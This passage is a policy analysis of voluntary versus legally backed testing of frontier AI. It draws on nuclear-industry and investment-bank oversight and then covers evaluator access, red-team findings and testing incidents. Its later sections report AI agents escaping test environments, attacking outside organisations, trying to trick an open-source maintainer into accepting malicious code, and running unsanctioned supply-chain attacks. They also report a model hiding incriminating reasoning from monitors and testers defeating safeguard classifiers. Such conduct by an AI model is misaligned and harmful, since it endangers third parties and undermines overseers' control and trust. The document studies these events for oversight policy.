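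Federal law had displaced neither act by June 2026. Pillsbury, a law firm, described two federal moves against state AI laws at that time. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them, and the Justice Department had decided to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The draft has no legal force, and the lawsuit concerns a different kind of law. In November the federal government was still working on its own reporting standards, so California's law was probably the main American statute requiring AI developers to report incidents.

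### What each side has going for it

The best argument for voluntary terms is that they can be agreed quickly. The US institute announced its first agreements less than a year after the government announced the institute. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers more than five years later. The comparison is a little unfair because the Act covers far more than testing, but speed matters when a generation of models can be released and replaced within months.

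Voluntary terms may also give evaluators more access than a law would. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and they might be less open with an agency that could fine them for what it found. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, which is evidence that companies cooperate, though we can't tell from this what they held back. When CAISI's political instructions changed, it could also renegotiate its agreements without going to Congress. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require working with the government and others.

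Because a voluntary agreement is flexible, a government that supports it can improve it, but a government that doesn't can weaken or drop it, and so can the companies. A legal duty lasts until lawmakers repeal it, and it applies equally to competitors. Testing takes engineers' time and may delay a release, so under a voluntary scheme a company that cooperates is at a disadvantage to a less careful rival that doesn't. That disadvantage is likely to grow as competition gets tighter, and it would be greatest for a company whose model had just failed a test.

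Events in 2026 strengthened the case for legal duties, at least for reporting incidents. That summer an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. The Express Tribune reports that the companies disclosed some of them only after independent researchers had discovered them.

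A legal duty is probably more necessary for reporting incidents than for giving the government access to models. If a company stops sending its models for testing, CAISI will notice by release day at the latest, but an incident that a company keeps quiet about may stay hidden unless outside researchers happen to find it. A law wouldn't reveal such incidents by itself, but it could punish concealment and protect employees who speak up. Companies might look less hard for incidents, though, if each one they found could bring a penalty. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by punishing failure to report and treating promptly reported incidents more leniently. The task force has discussed a similar approach that would let banks, energy companies and other critical services report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

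A government can also combine the two by running a voluntary scheme backed by a law for companies that won't cooperate. Nuclear operators and investment banks have both worked under voluntary oversight, with very different results.

### Who is left out

Even among large American companies, the two voluntary schemes have different members.

| Company | Testing agreement announced by CAISI, as of May 2026 | Signed the September 2026 accord |
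|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No |

Meta's absence from the companies listed with CAISI agreements in the May announcement is the most awkward, because its chief executive drafted an accord that calls for outside evaluation. Meta may have given officials access privately, and a company can have good controls without signing anything. But the public can't tell from a missing signature whether a company refused, is still negotiating, or was never asked.

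No Chinese developer takes part in either scheme. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A US statute could require foreign companies to submit to testing before they sold a model to Americans, but it could do little about a developer with no American business. The EU's law applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, but its fines likewise only work on companies with business or assets in Europe.

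Agreements with developers are both less necessary and less useful for open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It needed no agreement with the company, because anyone could download the weights. Evaluators can examine such a model as closely as they like and try to remove its safeguards themselves instead of asking for a special version. But they don't get the developer's internal documents, and they can't start until the model is public. If they find something dangerous, the developer can fix the next version, but neither an agreement nor a law can recall copies people have already downloaded. Officials can still tell banks, hospitals and software makers which attacks to prepare for.

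## What keeps voluntary oversight working: nuclear plants and investment banks

Every US utility with a nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants and grades them. No law requires utilities to join. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set up a voluntary scheme for supervising investment banks, and the five largest joined. By the time the SEC closed the scheme in 2008, Bear Stearns had collapsed, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a rescue sale.

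INPO belongs to the industry it inspects, so CAISI is more like the SEC. But members of both the INPO and SEC schemes could in principle refuse inspection, as AI developers can under their agreements with CAISI.

### Why nuclear operators agreed to inspect each other

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies.

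The utilities were mainly protecting themselves. Before the accident, each had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO's early years. Afterwards they saw a badly run plant anywhere in the country as a threat to all of them, because another meltdown could turn the public against nuclear power.

The utilities would also share the cost of a serious accident, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage exceeds what the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this law made the owners each other's insurers and so led to INPO. But the utilities already shared this liability before Three Mile Island and didn't inspect each other, so their fear after the accident probably mattered more.

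### Inspections, grades and a private meeting

When the oil spill commission looked at INPO, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Its inspection teams usually had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and looked at how the plant trained its staff and learned from its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

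INPO had about 400 employees and paid them as well as the industry did, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that government inspectors often face. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Utilities fund INPO, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether it can be impartial while depending on them.

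INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants that got a 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

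The public never sees the grades, and a US appeals court has allowed the NRC to keep INPO's reports confidential. INPO does tell the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant.

The grades also affect insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, can see them and charges well-graded sites less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer would soon consider cancelling its cover.

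### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention took more than three years. In December 1984 its inspectors found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive, met him privately and sent another team to check on progress. In the autumn of 1986 its grade improved slightly, to a 4.

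On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had also played video games and fought with rubber bands, and that once everyone in the control room had been asleep.

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. Pate gave a different account in a January 1988 letter, which Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers without result, then reported the operators to the NRC. The commission also says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for months after receiving one.

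INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. Pate bypassed the chief executive and wrote to the board, blaming senior management for a culture that "down played, rejected, or ignored problems". He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. The company's president resigned about three weeks later and the chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

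The NRC announced a fine of $1.25 million, its largest at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. But the shutdown cost far more. A company spokesman put the cost at $300 million by April 1989, when the NRC allowed the plant to restart.

INPO had seen the trouble more than two years before the NRC shut down the plant, but it couldn't make the company deal with it. After the shutdown, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, and INPO's opinion became much harder to ignore. Peer pressure seems to have worked best here when a regulator had already made resisting it riskier for the company.

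### What the performance figures can prove

US reactors have run much better since INPO's early years. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced around 91%, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, gave these figures to the oil spill commission, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

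It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The institute covered every US plant, so there is no comparable group outside it. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to try to isolate the institute's effect. They found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, Camacho reports, but such models depend heavily on their assumptions.

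These are also mostly measures of reliability, and the public cares more about meltdowns. No US power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with a rate as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 15 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

The United States came close to a nuclear accident in 2002. That March, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the top of the steel vessel that holds the core. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Beneath it, only the vessel's thin stainless steel liner still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

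NRC investigators found that signs of the corrosion dated back to at least 1998. On its two-year schedule, INPO would have inspected the plant during that time, probably twice. Because its reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether its inspectors missed the corrosion or noticed it and failed to get it fixed. The NRC did no better, and its regional office had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, according to notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the regulator, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to learn from earlier experience, as *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* recounts.

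A leaked INPO report blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). If that is right, high output can be a misleading sign of safety, since a plant that puts off cleaning and repairs will run for more of the year until something breaks.

### Five banks volunteer for supervision

The SEC created its Consolidated Supervised Entities program to fill a gap in the law. The agency already regulated investment banks' broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their customers. But no law required anyone to supervise a whole investment banking group, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox explained in remarks that the SEC published in May 2008. Under the program, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns agreed to let the SEC examine their parent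 companies and otherwise unregulated affiliates.

The investment banks had two reasons to agree to voluntary SEC oversight, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The European Union was going to restrict the operations of American banks that had no supervisor for the whole group. The SEC also let participating banks use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their broker-dealers needed, which was more favourable to them than the standard rule.

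The investment banks got both rewards for joining voluntary oversight, and a bank could keep them even if it took bigger risks with mortgages. In contrast, a nuclear plant paid more for its insurance if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave it a worse grade.

### What the supervisors knew about Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns ran out of money in a week in March 2008, when lenders lost confidence in it. JP Morgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then examined how the agency had supervised Bear Stearns.

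Bear Stearns had met the program's requirements for capital and for liquidity, meaning cash and assets it could sell quickly. But the liquidity test assumed that a bank in trouble could still borrow against good collateral, and in March lenders refused to make such loans.

The program also set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital. Bear Stearns' ratio was about 33 to 1, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

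The SEC's staff had seen many of the dangers. They knew that the bank's mortgage holdings had exceeded its own internal limits, that its risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that these managers worked too close to the traders they were supposed to check. The inspector general found that the staff made no effort to limit the bank's mortgage holdings or reduce its leverage.

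The SEC was also behind on basic checks. It admitted four of the five banks to the program before it had finished inspecting them. In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections to another division, which hadn't completed any 18 months later. The whole program had about 25 staff. Bank employees told the inspector general that inspection results would have been useful because they would have shown best practices and how each bank compared with the others. The chief executives of INPO's member companies get that kind of comparison every year.

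The inspector general didn't claim that poor supervision caused the collapse, and the audit wasn't designed to find the cause.

### Whether the voluntary design was to blame

When SEC Chairman Cox ended the CSE program in September 2008, he said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked had weakened the program's authority (SEC, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, 2008).

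The audit partly supports him. SEC staff told the inspector general that the banks' freedom to leave caused tension when the agency wanted to impose stricter requirements. The staff also acted as if they had no mandate to make Bear Stearns raise more capital while it was above the required minimum.

But Cox's explanation was convenient for the SEC because it shifted the blame from the staff's failures to the law. The agency didn't need new powers to finish its inspections. It also had more leverage than Cox implied, because a bank that left the program would have lost its favourable capital rules and might have faced restrictions in Europe. And compulsory supervision by their own regulator didn't save Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies that failed in the same month the program ended.

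### How AI developers compare

The clearest difference between the two schemes is that only one was backed by legal power. The NRC could close Peach Bottom, but the SEC could not force a bank's parent company to stay in its scheme. The oil spill commission gives another example of a voluntary scheme without legal backing, in which US electric utilities wrote their own plan for managing toxic coal ash and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

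AI developers face a legal backstop in the European Union but not in the United States. The White House can withdraw government business, but when it did that to Anthropic, the reason wasn't a failed safety test. A backstop can also weaken over time. The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped create.

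Companies have a reason to watch each other when an accident at one hurts them all. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to phase out nuclear power, although nothing had gone wrong at a German plant. There are signs of this in AI, where the White House demanded incident reports from every company after Anthropic's visa incident. But an AI company can also gain from a rival's accident, because customers can switch to another model within days. The investment banks did share a loss, as all five failed, were sold or became ordinary bank holding companies within about six months, but the program had given them no way to restrain each other beforehand.

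A measure of good practice that everyone accepts can still miss the main danger. Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. The banks also had an agreed measure, an international standard for capital, but Bear Stearns met it until it collapsed. AI developers and governments broadly agree on which dangers to test for, including biological weapons and hacking, and CAISI has drafted guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users. But developers and governments have no common standard for how much help is too much. Most companies decide that for themselves, and the NSA's threshold for hacking is classified.

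AI developers have a weaker financial reason to cooperate than utilities do. No insurer is publicly known to base AI developers' premiums on government test results, and a company that delays a release for testing may lose sales to a rival. Companies that want government contracts have more reason to cooperate. The Trump administration's plan to hold developers liable for harm could eventually add a stronger incentive, because an insurer facing large claims would want to see test results before setting premiums.

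The last condition, a small number of similar firms, probably helped INPO less than the fact that most utilities had local monopolies. An inspector on loan from another utility therefore wasn't working for a competitor. The investment banks' scheme failed even though there were only five of them. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced American models, and they use broadly similar methods, but they compete with each other, so an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would be working for a rival. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator expected the same difficulty in the oil industry, where inspections could reveal trade secrets to rivals. That is a good argument for using government evaluators for AI, because they don't sell competing products.

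INPO is finding newcomers harder to recruit. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. Another hoped to join within the year, and several said it was possible. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says that new companies haven't seen the benefits of INPO and are more likely to regard it as red tape. These companies will still need a licence and insurance to run commercial plants in the United States, whereas a Chinese developer can release an open-weight model without either.

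### When it pays a company to stay

A simple calculation helps to explain why the backstop matters so much. A company that cares only about money will let evaluators in when

cost of access + cost of delay < expected cost of refusing.

A company's expected cost of refusing is the goodwill and business it would lose, plus any fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose, for illustration, that giving evaluators access costs a company $5 million in staff time and security, and that testing delays its release by a week, which costs another $10 million, so taking part costs $15 million in total. If the company refuses, it has a 10% chance of losing a government contract worth $100 million, an expected loss of $10 million. Refusing therefore saves it $5 million on average.

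Now suppose the company suspects its new model has a serious problem. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the test will lead to a longer delay costing $200 million. This adds $60 million to the expected cost of taking part, bringing it to $75 million.

| Penalty for refusing | Expected cost of refusing | Company expecting no trouble (cost $15 million) | Company expecting trouble (cost $75 million) |
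|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| $1 million, certain | $11 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| $300 million, 10% chance | $40 million | Takes part | Refuses |
| $300 million, 50% chance | $160 million | Takes part | Takes part |

A fine of $1 million, about the size of the largest penalty under California's AI law, does not change which companies join testing, even if it is certain to be imposed. A much larger fine that the government rarely imposes persuades a company that expects no trouble to join, but a company with a suspect model still stays out. A weakly enforced law could therefore produce high participation and still miss the model that most needs testing.

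The expected cost of refusing also limits how much an overseer can ask for. In this example, if there is no penalty, the evaluator can expect the company to refuse any request that would cost it more than $10 million. The SEC had a similar problem with Bear Stearns. If it had demanded a large and expensive cut in the bank's mortgage holdings, the bank might have found it cheaper to leave the program. A nuclear utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, so INPO can ask for a great deal.

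Real companies care about more than money. Several AI developers have given CAISI access without any threat of a fine, perhaps because their leaders want their models to be safe, value the evaluators' advice or hope to avoid stricter rules. Any of these motives would make taking part more attractive than it appears in the table.

The calculation also doesn't predict how candid a company will be once it has joined. Philadelphia Electric was a member of INPO throughout the Peach Bottom affair, but at first it refused to show Pate's staff its investigation into the sleeping operators. It gave way only after Pate told the company that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts.

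## Giving evaluators access, and what their tests have found

A company that agrees to testing still decides how much the testers see. It can let officials type questions into a finished chatbot, or it can give them a version of the model without its safeguards, along with the records of its own tests. The company can describe either as cooperation, but a test that finds nothing wrong is much stronger evidence of safety when testers have the second kind of access.

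### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends ordinary queries and reads the answers, as any customer could. A dangerous answer proves that the model can give one. If the answer is harmless, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, refused to share it, or needed a differently worded question. This access poses almost no security risk to the developer, although officials who try an unreleased model could leak what it can do.

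Most outside audits in 2024 were "black-box", meaning that the auditor saw only what went into a system and what came out. That year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries may miss failures that unusual prompts set off, can't study a system's parts separately, and can't tell the developer much about how to fix the problems they find.

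The next level is access to a version with safeguards removed, which lets an evaluator measure what a model can do, not just what it is willing to do. The difference can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave the model, released in September 2026, a set of questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, it scored 48%, or 63% after adjusting for refusals. An evaluator who mistook refusals for inability would have underrated the model by 15 points. But criminals would also most like to use the version without safeguards, so the developer has to guard the testers' accounts closely.

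Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers usually see a summary at most. An evaluator who can read the full reasoning can sometimes tell that a model suspected a test, planned to deceive someone, or knew an answer and held it back. Developers' main worry about sharing it is that a competitor could train a rival model on the text. This evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

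Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. An evaluator allowed to fine-tune a model can find out how easily someone could undo its safety training, or bring out a skill that it doesn't show when asked. These tests matter most for models that customers can fine-tune, and for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The developer can run the extra training on its own computers, but it must then safeguard a model deliberately made more dangerous.

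Evaluators can learn things from internal documents and conversations with staff that they could not learn by prompting the system, such as what the company's own tests found, which weaknesses it already knows about and how its filters work. This information can also save them weeks of searching. But an attacker who obtained the documents would know where to start, and some of the documents contain trade secrets.

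The highest level of access is to the model's weights, the numbers the developer set during training that determine how the model responds. With the weights, an evaluator can study what happens inside the model as it answers, use mathematical methods to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and run as many tests as it likes without the developer watching. If the weights leaked, the developer could not undo the leak. The developer can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on the developer's machines, but it can then see what they are testing.

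An evaluator with deeper access, who knows how a filter works and whose account the company has promised not to ban, will find holes that an ordinary criminal would probably miss. These findings help the company repair the filter, but they exaggerate how easily an outsider could get through. To estimate the danger to the public, someone also has to attack the finished product with every protection switched on.

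### What the US and British evaluators have had

Most of the public detail comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, models without some of their guardrails, and its related internal policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also let the institute read the reasoning of its safety monitors, which are separate models that watch for misuse, and switched off some protections so the institute could test the others separately. Casper and colleagues had complained that auditors couldn't isolate protections in this way.

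Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also saw the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each conversation, so they knew at once whether a new attempt had come closer to getting through.

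| Level of access | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | Yes, "frequently" | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Visible reasoning | Not publicly known | Yes, for OpenAI's safety monitors |
| Fine-tuning | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Internal documents and staff | Yes, from Anthropic; some details of one product's design from OpenAI | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
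| Weights | Only if the developer has published them | Only if the developer has published them |

The evaluators may have had more access than the table shows, since the companies had reasons not to describe everything. They may also have less now, since the two posts only cover work done by September 2025. Nobody has published a similar list for Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, the companies that signed with CAISI in May 2026.

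### Flaws in ChatGPT and Claude

The US and British institutes ran their first joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved 45%. The American testers also got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published both sets of results after the companies released the models.

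By 2025 the evaluators were also helping to fix the products they tested. In July CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

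The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker. OpenAI wrote that CAISI held this view, whereas CyberScoop attributes it to OpenAI's engineers. The danger became clear only after CAISI's team kept working on the problem. CAISI had tried the agent before release, but it found these flaws in the released version, so customers had been exposed to them.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its classifiers. It did not publish how long these fixes took.

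According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, the testers could still find an attack that worked across a range of harmful requests, but they set off many warnings while developing it. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost their account before finishing. Catching attackers before they succeed is a reasonable standard for a filter, since a company can rarely make one that nobody can beat. But this works only if someone acts on the warnings and attackers don't spread their attempts across many accounts.

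Both agencies tested the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic described five kinds of weakness the agencies found, but not the total number of flaws or how quickly it fixed them. It patched one kind directly and used others to improve its filters. After the agencies found one serious attack, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would have left similar ones possible.

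NIST and UK AISI both announced this work by directing readers to the companies' posts, so the companies decided which flaws the public heard about. They had an interest in choosing flaws they had already fixed. Still, they admitted to some embarrassing failures, and the evaluators endorsed the posts.

### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos

Since then CAISI has published less and less, so the best public evidence from 2026 is British. Much of it concerns Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with unusual skill at hacking. UK AISI tests such models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A range called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

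In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve a year earlier. It did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

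Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a reliable tool. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5).

UK AISI acknowledged that the simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether the model would get into well-defended ones.

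A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a difference of at least three successes would occur about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

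UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means the length would grow nearly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though UK AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

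Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it is less reassuring about the general level of danger, because two companies had reached this level of hacking ability within months of each other.

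### When a test reaches real people

UK AISI's own testing went wrong in July 2026, when AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected with the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

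In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were alert, and there was no technical barrier to stop the model.

The models began acting outside their task on 25 July, and the institute noticed on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no system for watching the test as it happened, and having one might have let them stop the runs three days earlier.

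Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs with correct instructions. By October the institute had concluded that alignment failures, in which a model fails to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed to the incident (UK AISI, 2026).

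On the day UK AISI disclosed its incident, a second independent tester reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to break into outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of September, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents.

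Outside investigators at a security firm helped bring one set of cases to light. They spent 48 hours studying public traces of OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and others between March and September. The agents seem to have been looking for health statistics and similar data, possibly as part of an evaluation. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found that the agents had got into some websites' staging environments, where developers try out changes, and had probed the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Some records had been erased, so the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

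Companies' own tests have caused at least as much trouble as government ones. But a government evaluator asks for the most dangerous version of a model, and often has fewer engineers than the company to contain it. The public can't see whether the evaluator's agreements with developers settle who pays if a test harms a third party.

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify any internet access, and is building monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and testing after its agent attacked Hugging Face. Its monitoring system now alerts people who can stop a model's work, and the company paused projects that didn't meet the new rules. But containment makes tests less realistic, because a model cut off from the internet may fail for lack of a tool that any real attacker could download.

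### The latest results

UK AISI tried to get round this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's release, the institute tested whether it would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise, as Mythos 5 had done. The institute used other AI models to simulate everything GPT-6 Astra saw, including the internet, so that no action could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that it did so in 29.2% of the simulations.

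OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describing the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results may be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered ordinary coding work, whereas UK AISI used hacking exercises with the filters against hacking switched off. A model could behave better in most work and worse on hacking tasks. A customer reading only the company's figures would not have known about the possible problem with hacking tasks, which is a good argument for having an outside tester choose some of the tests.

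On 1 December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Designers of most ranges plant a weakness for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted weakness, and the institute had put its design through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

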